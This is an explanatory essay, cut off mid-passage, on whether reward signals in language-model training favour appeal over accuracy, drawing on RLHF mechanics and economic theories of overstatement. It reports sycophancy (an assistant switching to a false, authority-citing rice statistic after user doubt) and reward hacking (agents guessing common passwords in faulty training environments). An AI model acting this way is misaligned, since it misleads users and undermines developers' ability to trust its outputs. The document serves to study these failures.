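# Do reward signals for language models favour audience appeal over accuracy?

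## How ratings of answers become a training signal

A language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it further to work as an assistant. In much of this later training, people or programs compare or score the model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. Any score or choice that a developer uses in this way is a reward signal. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgements. A long-standing worry is that such signals may favour answers that people like over answers that are true.

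*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) prints two successive answers from one assistant about which country produced the most rice in 2020. The first, which is correct, reads "China was the largest producer of rice in 2020." After the user expressed doubt, the assistant answered "According to FAO data, India was the largest producer of rice in 2020", citing the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. If raters were asked to choose between these answers, anyone who knew the statistics, or spent a minute finding them, would pick the first. But a rater with forty more comparisons to get through may well pick the second, because it names an authority and sounds as if its author had looked the figure up.

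Here, appeal means anything other than correctness that makes an audience choose an answer, such as confidence, length, formatting or agreement with what the reader already thinks. Accuracy is whether an answer is true, or supported by the evidence its author had. The two often coincide, because people who understand a subject tend to explain it clearly, and a reader who can check a claim will usually reject a false one however well it reads. If they always coincided, training on either would produce the same model, so the question concerns the cases where they differ. Sharma and colleagues credit Ajeya Cotra with hypothesising in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, that training on human judgements could produce answers that appeal to the judges but are wrong.

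Researchers have defined agreement more exactly than any other kind of appeal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the view in the user's message, regardless of whether that view is right. They count an answer as sycophantic only when it endorses a false view. This definition excludes answers that are wrong through ignorance when the user has given no opinion.

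### From ratings to a reward model

RLHF starts with preference ratings, in which a person chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers ask for comparisons partly because scores out of ten are hard to combine, since one rater may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. But training needs judgements on far more new answers than people could read. Developers therefore use the preference ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score.

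The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Suppose 100 raters compare the two rice answers and 60 choose India. The score gap that reproduces this split is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, so a reward model that fits the ratings exactly will score the false answer about 0.41 higher than the true one. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them.

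Training adjusts the reward model's parameters over many thousands of pairs of answers to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. The push is stronger when the model had assigned a lower probability to the rater's choice.

This step discards information about who the raters were and why they chose as they did. Of the 60 people who chose India, some may have believed it, some may have liked the citation, and a few may have clicked the wrong button. The 40 who chose China might all be experts in agriculture. The formula treats them all as one population that prefers India by 60 to 40. The reward model also has to score answers that no rater saw, and it can do so only through features those answers share with the rated ones. If answers that cited an authority tended to win, a citation may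 raise the score of an answer on an unrelated subject. Shapira and colleagues call any systematic tilt in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". The formula favours neither appeal nor accuracy, so whether the reward tilts towards appeal depends on what raters prefer.

### From a reward model to a trained policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For the rice question, the policy might put most of the probability on "China" and "India" and a little on everything else. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring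 answers more probable. This repeats over many prompts.

Left to itself, that loop would chase the reward model's score wherever it led, including into strange text that happens to score well because nothing like it appeared among the rated answers. The standard objective therefore has a brake. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

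Here x is the prompt, y is an answer drawn from π, E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of such answers, and π_base is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is now than at the start. For a model that began by giving the two rice answers equally often, the divergence is zero if the model has not changed, about 0.19 if it now gives one of them 80% of the time, and about 0.64 if it gives one 99% of the time.

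The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. A small β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a large β lets it move far for a little extra reward. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat β as a measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes towards high-scoring answers. Neither term of the objective includes truth. The reward term measures whatever the reward model learned to score, and the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model whether that model was right or wrong.

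Best-of-N is a cruder way to use the same scores. The developer draws N answers from the model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 1 there is no selection, and raising N increases the optimisation pressure. Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters unchanged, which makes it easy to set up and analyse, though a developer can also train the model on the winning answers afterwards. For either method, researchers need mathematics and experiments to work out how rising pressure affects a slight preference for appeal.

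### Who or what gives the reward

The reward in the objective does not have to come from a person. Developers can use four main sources, which differ in how close they come to measuring accuracy.

Paid raters are the traditional source of ratings, and AI companies still use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" as one of its crowd workers' jobs, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data. Paid raters can follow instructions and look things up, but they may not have the time or expertise to catch an error.

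Users' votes or clicks cost the developer almost nothing. A user presses a thumbs-up button, picks one of two answers, or comes back the next day. Users know better than any hired rater what they wanted, but they often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the response is correct. Outsiders can't easily tell how much votes and clicks contribute to training in 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) allows for training on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to their privacy settings, and Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps. Neither company's summary specifies whether a vote or a click serves as a reward, and the chats might supply only prompts or example text.

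AI judges are language models that score an answer or choose between two. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues described AI-generated preference judgements as the more recent approach. They are now an ordinary part of training. Anthropic describes graders in reinforcement learning that may be language models or fixed rules, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably another model. A judge given a reference answer can come fairly close to checking accuracy, but a judge without one is limited by its own knowledge and may be swayed by the same appealing qualities that sway human readers.

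A written marking scheme can still favour longer answers. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, awards points for each criterion an answer meets, and a longer answer has more chances to meet one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this. On the version of the test for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses almost six points. The correction applies to a test, not to a training reward, but a developer who trained on such a marking scheme without it would reward length.

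Of the four, only automatic checks score correctness directly. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the output with the expected result. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with it. A confident tone does not raise the score in any of these checks. Anthropic's fixed-rule rewards can be automatic checks of this kind, and Google DeepMind lists theorem-proving data among the material for reinforcement learning. But no program can check the answers to most of what people ask an assistant, such as whether to accept a job offer or how to read a poem.

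Even where a check exists, it measures only what its designer specified. When a reward based on such a check favours bad answers, Shapira and colleagues treat this as a specification failure. They contrast it with a learned reward, which can favour bad answers because it has faithfully reproduced the raters' preferences. Anthropic found faulty specifications in its own training, where some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the reward favoured attempts that guessed common ones. The company then audited all its computer-use environments, judged that around half either encouraged such hacks or left room for them, and temporarily withdrew those from future training runs. This fault has little to do with appeal, since no audience was involved, but it is a reason not to assume that an automatic reward is accurate.

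The leading developers mix their sources of reward and do not publish the proportions. OpenAI is the least specific of the three. Its card for GPT-6 Astra describes reinforcement learning with improved grading and penalties for cheating, but the section on training does not identify the graders. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", which could cover preference ratings or only example answers. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of a current model's reward depends on whether someone liked an answer.

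Developers do not always know what a reward signal favours. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* is a rare public account of one that went wrong, after the company's models began peppering their answers with mentions of goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces the problem to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, in which a reward meant to pick out good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the signal, which rewarded style and operated alongside whatever rewarded correctness. Its designers discovered what it favoured only after the models had reached the public.

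### Calibration and private knowledge

A confident tone is not always mere appeal, because sometimes it carries information. Whether it does depends on two properties of the speaker.

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level.

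Private knowledge is what a speaker knows about the quality of its own product or answer that an outside observer doesn't. For example, the owner of a used car knows how often it has broken down, but a buyer can see only its appearance.

A reader learns something from a firm statement or a hedge (wording that marks a statement as uncertain) only if the speaker has private knowledge and bases the wording on it. The reward in the objective above depends only on the prompt and the answer. If one model worked out that China grew the most rice, another guessed it, and both wrote the same sentence, either a reward model or an automatic check would give both the same score.

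## Why sellers who compete for attention overstate their claims

A rater choosing between two answers is in much the same position as a buyer who has only the sellers' descriptions. Economists have studied that buyer for more than fifty years. In their theories, how far sellers overstate depends mostly on what they know about their own products and what they lose by making false claims. The comparison is imperfect because a language model may have no intention to sell or deceive. But training that makes the answers raters prefer more frequent can lead to the same claims that a calculating seller would choose.

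### When claims are free

Suppose five shops sell headphones online. Each shop knows whether its battery lasts ten hours or twenty, buyers cannot find out before paying, and nobody punishes a false description. If buyers believed the claim "twenty hours", every shop with a ten-hour battery would make it too. So all five shops write "twenty hours", and a buyer who understands the situation learns nothing from the descriptions. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify.

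The standard account, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), studies equilibria, where neither the speaker nor the listener could gain by changing behaviour alone. In these equilibria, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the messages become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

For example, suppose an investment's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The client wants to invest an amount equal to the quality, the adviser wants the client to invest 0.1 more than that, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from the amount they want. The adviser cannot credibly report "0.5", because they would also want to report it when the quality was 0.4. But they can credibly report "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. A client who hears "low" invests 0.15,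 the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" invests 0.65. When the quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants an investment of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they gain nothing by saying "high" below 0.3 or "low" above it. If the adviser wanted the client to invest at least 0.25 more than the quality, no message would carry information.

A seller competing for attention wants the buyer to choose it whatever the truth is. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, analyse speakers who care only about what the listener does. Every message such a speaker uses must bring it the same payoff, since otherwise it would send only the most profitable one. When the speaker has a single proposal to promote, talk therefore benefits neither side.

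A seller with several things to promote can convey some information. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. One reform is good and the other bad, with even odds. The lawmaker passes a reform when more than 75% sure that it is the good one, and is indifferent at exactly 75%. The think tank gains 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and nothing from the status quo. If the lawmaker simply trusted its advice, it would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. Three out of four of these recommendations are then correct, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent, and the lawmaker follows half of them. Either recommendation earns the think tank 1 on average, so it has no reason to misuse one of them. The think tank stays credible only by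 making its recommendations of reform 2 unreliable enough that the lawmaker does not always follow them.

A seller can still credibly tell a buyer which of its products is best if they look equally promising in advance and it earns the same from any sale. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) makes the broader point that an expert whose bias is obvious can be credible when comparing one dimension with another. By the same reasoning, a reader might trust an assistant trained only to win approval when it ranks its own three suggestions, but not when it describes all three as excellent.

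When sellers can make any claim without penalty, they also lose the reward for quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked this out for used cars, whose quality only their owners know. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw too. At any price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at only three quarters of p, so no cars are sold. The average loss is half a unit of value per car, and honest sellers bear it too.

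Akerlof argues that when buyers judge by an average, the return to good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, and hardly any goes to the seller who supplied it. Training a language model has a similar problem, since a checked answer and a guess in the same words get the same score. The collapse of trade that Akerlof describes has no close counterpart in training, because a model cannot withdraw its best answers the way an owner can withdraw a good car.

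### When a false claim costs something

Most false claims have some downside for whoever makes them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying figures, and people's reluctance to lie, which experiments have found. In Kartik's theory, a seller knows its own quality and can claim any quality, but the downside grows the further the claim is from the truth. Almost every seller claims to be better than it is. Buyers expect this and discount the claims, so they are not deceived on average.

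Suppose, for illustration, that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a seller gains one unit for each unit of quality buyers attribute to it but loses 5d² units by exaggerating its quality by d. Exaggerating slightly more gains one unit per unit of exaggeration and loses 10d, so all but the worst sellers stop at about d = 0.1. A seller of quality 0.5 therefore claims 0.6, and buyers subtract 0.1. If it honestly claimed 0.5, buyers would take its quality to be 0.4. It would avoid the 0.05 loss from exaggerating but lose 0.1 in reputation.

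Claims in this example still rank most sellers correctly, but nobody can claim more than 1, so sellers with a quality above roughly 0.84 all make that claim and buyers cannot tell them apart. Kartik proves that some crowding at the top remains however heavily lying is penalised, as long as there is a highest possible claim and the best seller's penalty is lowest when it tells the truth. Claims come close to the truth when the penalty for lying is very high, while nearly all sellers crowd into the top claims when it is very low. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose employer also handles a company's share issue. Studies found that these analysts tend to give that company inflated recommendations, although their pay and reputation partly depend on accuracy.

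In this theory, gullible buyers can restrain an adviser with a modest bias, because a gullible client who believed a wild claim would go further than even the adviser wanted. But they don't restrain a seller who always gains from seeming better. That seller does best by making the highest claim to a gullible buyer, whatever the truth, so gullible buyers push all sellers towards the same claim, which then carries no information.

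Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, show that a small penalty for false claims can do harm in a market. In their analysis, two firms each know whether their own product is good or bad, and buyers infer quality from both prices and advertising. With no fine for lying, advertising is not credible and buyers rely on prices, which leads some of them to buy the worse product. A moderate fine makes good firms pay for advertising in order to compete, but it does not stop those mistaken purchases, so the money spent on advertising brings society no benefit. Low fines are always worse than none, and high fines help only if it is fairly cheap to communicate the truth. Because this result depends heavily on prices, it does not carry over directly to language models, but it does show that we can't generally assume a weak penalty will bring a proportionate share of a strong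 one's benefit.

### When buyers can check

Suppose a seller can stay silent but cannot lie, perhaps because buyers can test the product or a court would punish a false statement. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that the seller then discloses everything relevant, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Suppose an inspector gives each seller a certificate with one to five stars, all equally common, and each seller decides whether to show it. If everyone hid the certificate, buyers would assume three stars, so sellers with four or five would show theirs. The remaining sellers would then average two stars, so those with three would show theirs as well. That would lower the average to one and a half, and sellers with two stars would also show theirs. In the end, only one-star sellers have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, and buyers correctly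 assume that anyone hiding a certificate has one star. Lecture notes from MIT call this result and Akerlof's rough inverses of each other.

The argument fails when a seller might have nothing to show. Ronald Dye analysed this possibility in 1985 for company managers who might have received no news. In the star example, suppose that the inspector never visited half of the sellers, and that they cannot prove it. Sellers with three or more stars still show their certificates, but those with one or two stay silent. Buyers cannot tell them from the uninspected sellers, so they value every silent seller at about 2.6 stars, which is too high for a two-star seller and too low for an uninspected seller of average quality. Someone who reads an answer without any evidence in it has the same difficulty, because the model may have found unfavourable evidence and left it out, or may never have looked.

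Limited attention causes a different failure. Milgrom considered a seller who has many test results and shows only the best few, because the buyer can't take in more. A careful buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result shown and is not misled, but a buyer who took the shown results as typical would overestimate the product even though every number was true.

That shortage of attention can be severe. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) cites an estimate that a doctor would need six hundred hours to skim one month's published research relevant to general practice. Drug companies marketing to doctors cannot falsify facts, but they can design a pamphlet so that the most favourable evidence stands out.

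### When sellers do not know their own quality

Every seller so far has had private knowledge to reveal or hide, but sellers can overstate without it. The economist Bengt Holmström showed this with a theory of managers' careers in which neither the manager nor the employer knows how talented the manager is. The employer judges talent by results, so the manager works harder to improve the results and look more talented, which economists call signal jamming.

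The same reasoning applies to a seller who can polish a demonstration. Suppose the buyer sees a signal

s = q + a + noise,

where q is the product's quality, which neither side knows, and a is the exaggeration that the seller adds at a cost of a²/2. Quality varies across sellers with variance 4 around an average m, and the noise also has variance 4, with both following the usual bell curve. The buyer should then give the signal a weight of

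w = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5

and estimate quality as

m + 0.5 × (s − â − m),

where â is the exaggeration the buyer expects. Half of any surprise in the demonstration goes down to quality and half to luck.

Suppose each unit of perceived quality is worth 2 to the seller. One more unit of exaggeration raises the signal by 1 and the buyer's estimate by 0.5, so the seller gains 1. At exaggeration level *a*, the marginal cost of exaggerating further is *a*, so the seller stops at *a* = 1. This result does not depend on the product's true quality or the buyer's expectation, so every seller exaggerates by the same amount.

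Buyers who expect the exaggeration set â = 1, subtract it, and are right on average. Each seller has then spent 0.5 for the same perceived quality it would have had if nobody had exaggerated. But a seller that stopped alone would do worse. Buyers would still subtract 1, which would lower its perceived quality by 0.5, so it would lose 1 and save only 0.5. All sellers therefore overstate their products, though none lies about a known fact. Naive buyers, who set â = 0, overestimate every product by 0.5.

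In general, the exaggeration equals the value of a unit of perceived quality times the weight w. Fiercer competition raises that value, because a slight edge in perceived quality then wins more customers. If the value doubles to 4, so does the exaggeration, and naive buyers overestimate quality by a full unit. Sellers also exaggerate more when buyers have good reason to rely on the demonstration. If the value stays at 2 but the noise variance falls from 4 to 1, w rises to 0.8 and the exaggeration grows to 1.6.

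If every seller exaggerates by 1, even a naive buyer who picks the best demonstration picks the same seller as if none had exaggerated. The comparison becomes less reliable when some sellers find exaggeration easier. If exaggerating by a costs one seller only a²/4, that seller exaggerates by 2, and a naive buyer thinks it half a unit better than an equally good rival.

Like the naive buyer, a reward model can fail to discount exaggeration. It learns from ratings of older answers, so if the policy later exaggerates more than those answers did, the scores do not correct for the increase until the developer collects new ratings. The policy can learn to exaggerate without knowing how accurate it is, as long as a more confident version of an answer tends to score higher, whether the answer is right or wrong.

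### When forecasters compete

Forecasting ought to discourage overstatement, since everyone eventually sees the outcome. In a 2007 paper, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler studied forecasters who also care about doing better than other forecasters. According to LeCompte's summary in *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, such forecasters rationally report extreme probabilities, giving up some accuracy to improve their standing against rivals, and the more competitive ones exaggerate more.

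A contest between two forecasters shows how competition leads to overstatement. Both know that the chance of rain is 60%. A common way to score forecasts is to penalise each forecaster by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who wants the lowest average penalty should report 0.6, which gives an average of 0.24. Now suppose a prize goes to whoever has the lower penalty on the day. If one forecaster reports 0.6, the other can report 0.61 and win whenever it rains, which is 60% of the time. The first then does better with 0.62, and they continue to raise their reports until both say rain is certain. They then share the prize, and neither gains by backing down, because a lower report would win only 40% of the time. The average penalty has risen from 0.24 to 0.4.

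Both forecasters know the right probability but report a different one, so their public statements are miscalibrated even though their private beliefs are calibrated. Checking the outcomes does not prevent this, because the prize depends on beating a rival rather than on the score itself. Preference ratings are also contests between two answers, and a rater who does not know the outcome cannot even penalize an answer for being confidently wrong.

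According to LeCompte's summary, Lichtendahl and Winkler advise people who use such forecasts to move the stated probabilities back towards 50%. This helps only while they still differ. Once everyone reports certainty, as in the rain contest, a reader cannot tell which forecasts began at 60% and which at 95%.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Competition may instead make claims more accurate, because a seller has reason to hide its product's faults but its rivals have reason to point them out. Courts and newspapers have long depended on this argument. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when it holds for information that the listener can verify. If the listener is well informed and suitably suspicious, competition may be unnecessary, because even a single seller will disclose the information, by the star-certificate reasoning. If the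 listener is not, competition is not enough in general, but it can partly or wholly replace the listener's own knowledge and suspicion when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This last result is the most encouraging one for raters with little expertise.

Competition for attention does not by itself produce overstatement. *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024) models several senders who want only to keep the receiver consulting them and do not care what the receiver finally decides. They release their information over time and can withhold it but not falsify it. A sender without rivals prolongs the process until the burden of attending cancels out the information's entire value to the receiver. With rivals, the receiver can get all the information in the shortest possible time, provided that each sender's information is worth more when the others have revealed less.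 As the number of similar senders grows very large, the receiver learns the truth at once. If senders could lie, nothing in this argument would stop one from attracting attention with an invented discovery.

Sellers who do not know their own quality can also compete by letting buyers learn about their products. Jain and Whitmeyer study two such sellers, each of which decides how much a buyer can find out about its product. When attention takes the buyer no effort, full information is not an equilibrium. When it takes enough effort, the sellers can end up offering as much information as the buyer would choose to acquire. The buyer then plans to examine only one product, and examining either is equally useful for choosing between them. A seller gains nothing by withholding information, because the buyer could examine the other product instead. Other work on senders who choose what tests to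 run, including Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's 2017 papers, also finds that competition can increase what the audience learns.

All these results rely on hard evidence or honest tests. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) considers the more realistic case in which sources can misreport a fact, but larger distortions hurt them more. For example, a newspaper may want a city to build a bridge. It reports the truth when the bridge clearly would or clearly would not pay for itself. In close cases, it publishes the same favourable figure whether or not the bridge would pay for itself, so the city sometimes builds a bridge it should not. A second newspaper that knows the same facts and opposes the bridge can challenge that figure, but it can also misreport the facts itself.

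Sanesi and Vaccari find that a second source helps the reader if it loses enough by reporting falsely. As that loss grows, the second source's distortions disappear, while its presence continues to restrain the first. A sufficiently sceptical reader can get almost the whole truth from a single source, so competition does not improve on every single-source outcome. To compare the two arrangements fairly, Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to select among possible equilibria in both. Even then, competition can improve the reader's decisions but lower total welfare, which also includes the sources' gains and losses.

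Adding senders reveals much less of the truth when false claims carry no penalty. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends Sobel and Crawford's analysis to several senders and requires the results to hold under a broad range of beliefs about errors in what the senders observed. The senders' messages still convey only a range of possible values, so the receiver cannot learn the exact one. Thordal-Le Quement considers a receiver who pays to consult experts one after another without knowing which of them are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the receiver from consulting anyone else, and the receiver can end up worse off when more experts are available.

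The theories therefore disagree less about competition itself than about what rivals can do to each other. Rivalry favours the truth when false claims are impossible or carry a heavy penalty, and when a rival knows the damaging facts and gains by revealing them. It favours overstatement when each seller makes claims only about itself, nobody can check those claims easily, and the seller who looks best wins. Rivals can make up for an audience that is too trusting if their interests are opposed, but not if they all exaggerate in the same direction.

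An ordinary preference rating meets few of the conditions that favour truth. The two answers usually come from the same model or close relatives of it, and neither points out the other's mistakes, as it would under proposals for debate between models. A false citation, like the one in the rice example, doesn't lower an answer's rating unless the rater looks it up. Ratings will therefore probably favour appeal more strongly on questions where errors are harder for the rater to catch.

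## What people do when they are paid for attention

Economists can work out when a seller should overstate, but experiments and field data are needed to learn how people actually do it and whether audiences believe them.

### Writers paid for clicks

For *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers through the online marketplace Fiverr. Each wrote four short summaries of recent research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate, working from a page or two of material that included the paper's abstract and press release. The usual fee was $20, and everyone could earn a $5 bonus. Some writers earned it if a reader of their summary answered questions about the research correctly. Others earned it if a reader clicked to learn more, and the rest if a reader expected their summary to be the most shared.

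Coders who did not know which bonus a writer could earn split the 595 summaries into single statements and compared each with the source material. Summaries written to inform contained 5.5 statements on average. Of these, 4.3 were accurate, 0.35 were inaccurate because they misreported the material or left out something important, and 0.84 had no basis in the material. Writers offered the click bonus made about 0.6 fewer accurate statements per summary, and those offered the sharing bonus made about 0.8 fewer. They filled the space with new content, often about why the topic mattered to the reader. The average number of inaccurate statements stayed between 0.35 and 0.39 under every bonus.

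The style also changed. Exclamation marks appeared in 5% of summaries written under the informing bonus and in about 28% of those written under the click and sharing bonuses. Writers addressed the reader directly ("you will learn how to sleep better") in 15% of summaries under the informing bonus, 32% under the click bonus and 41% under the sharing bonus. Writers offered the click or sharing bonus were also less likely to mention who or what the researchers had studied.

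The steady count of inaccurate statements is a little less reassuring because the coders compared statements only with the source material. A writer could misquote nothing and still overclaim, or assert more than the finding supports, by telling readers to change their diet when the researchers had found only a correlation. Under the informing bonus, 29% of summaries drew an unsupported implication of this kind. The sharing bonus raised that by 12 percentage points, though the statistical evidence for the increase is borderline.

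Serra-Garcia then tested the summaries on readers recruited online. Readers who had only the summaries, and could look at them while answering, got 57% of questions right when the writer was offered a bonus for informing readers. The click bonus lowered this by 5.5 points and the sharing bonus by 6.8. Most of the loss was on questions about the sample, where correct answers fell from 51% to 38%. When readers had to answer from memory, they did worse with every kind of summary, and the gap narrowed to two or three points.

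Paying writers for attention also did some good. Readers clicked on 20% of the summaries written to inform, 25% of those written for clicks and 24% of those written for sharing, although the sharing result appeared in only one of the two click experiments. Readers who clicked received the writer's source material and then answered roughly 80% of questions correctly.

The click bonus raised the share of readers who clicked from 20% to 25%. The extra 5% gained about 25 points each by reading the material, which adds 1.25 points to the average, but the 75% who did not click lost 5.5 points each, which subtracts about 4. This rough calculation gives a net loss of just under 3 points, close to the 2.8 that Serra-Garcia measured. On these figures, clicks would have had to rise to about 34% for the gain to offset the loss.

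### Misleading by omission

One of the papers in the experiment found that a molecule in vegetables such as broccoli slows tumour growth. The researchers worked with mice and human cells, and a person would have to eat more than six pounds of these vegetables a day to get the effect. If a writer reports the finding without these details, many readers will think that broccoli protects them from cancer, even though every sentence is true.

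Serra-Garcia tested for such impressions by asking 501 further readers about five health behaviours in the summaries. Doctors officially recommend only one of the five, the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Even after reading summaries written to inform, between 50% and 72% of readers wrongly believed that doctors recommended the others. Summaries written for clicks raised a combined measure of such beliefs and of readers' intentions to act on them or encourage others to. The effect on each component alone was only marginally significant, and the sharing bonus had no significant effect. The click-paid summaries in this test had all drawn more clicks than the median, so the result describes the successful ones.

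Inaccurate statements made up 6% or 7% of the total under every bonus, but the share of accurate statements fell from 78% to 67% under the click bonus and 63% under the sharing bonus. A developer who penalised a language model only for false statements would therefore see almost no difference between the three sets of summaries.

Real readers often don't assume the worst about what a seller leaves out, though in theory they should protect themselves this way, as buyers do with the hidden star certificates. Farina and Leccese (2025) note that in experiments where the sender has one fact to disclose, senders frequently withhold bad news and receivers stay too optimistic about what is missing. In their own experiment, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report. In *Spin Doctors*, senders had to name a range that contained their true quality, so they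 could be vague but not false. A seller of quality 4 out of 10 could say "between 4 and 10", which rules out anything worse but leaves open the possibility of something better. Senders did this, and it systematically misled some receivers.

Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, write 360 summaries under similar instructions. It kept much closer to the source than the freelancers did. When told to inform, it averaged 5.4 statements per summary, of which 5.2 were accurate, 0.15 were inaccurate and 0.1 came from outside the material. When told to win clicks or shares, it made fewer accurate statements and gave less space to methods and findings, but it did not add new content in their place as the freelancers had. The effects were in the same direction as theirs but smaller. These results show how a model responds to a prompt asking for appeal. GPT-3.5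 had not been trained on clicks, and a model trained on an audience's choices might behave differently.

### Advisers who compete for customers

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore studied a narrower kind of appeal, how confidently an adviser states an estimate. In the first of three experiments, advisers competed to sell their advice. In the second, each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In the third experiment, competition still increased overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

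Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reprints a 2009 New Scientist report that describes the procedure. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely explains that advisers gave their estimates as percentages, such as 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on another range. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers sold more from the start, and the advice became more precise as the game went on. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers had only one adviser to accept or refuse. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this tendency.

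People are generally too sure of their own estimates, and Gaertig and Simmons (2023) point out that this must explain part of the overconfidence in advice. It can't easily explain the difference between the two arrangements, since having rivals shouldn't make an adviser more self-deceived. They also cite research suggesting that advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect uncertainty to count against them.

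That expectation may be partly wrong. In experiments by the same two researchers, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people thought less of advisers who lacked confidence. But they did not rate advice lower for including uncertainty, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, and sometimes they preferred it. Advisers can apparently be confident in their estimate while saying that the outcome is uncertain. However, these participants rated advice, while Moore's buyers had to choose one of four advisers, and a small preference matters more when only one can be chosen. Reactions to confidence also vary by audience. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

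How much people trust a confident adviser depends on whether they find out who was right. In the first study of *Cheap talk and credibility*, confident but inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings. When information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, people trusted confident advisers instead. They were also less likely to check confident advice, which makes a confident error more likely to go unnoticed.

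### Exaggeration that grows with practice

*Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012) reports an escalation similar to that in Moore's experiment, in a laboratory game with two biased senders. Both senders see a target number between −100 and 100, and each sends a number to a receiver who cannot see the target. The receiver then chooses a number and earns more the closer it is to the target. One sender wants a choice up to 50 below the target and the other wants one up to 50 above it, but neither reveals the exact distance it wants. Sixty-six people played as senders for 24 or 32 rounds, with new partners drawn at random each round.

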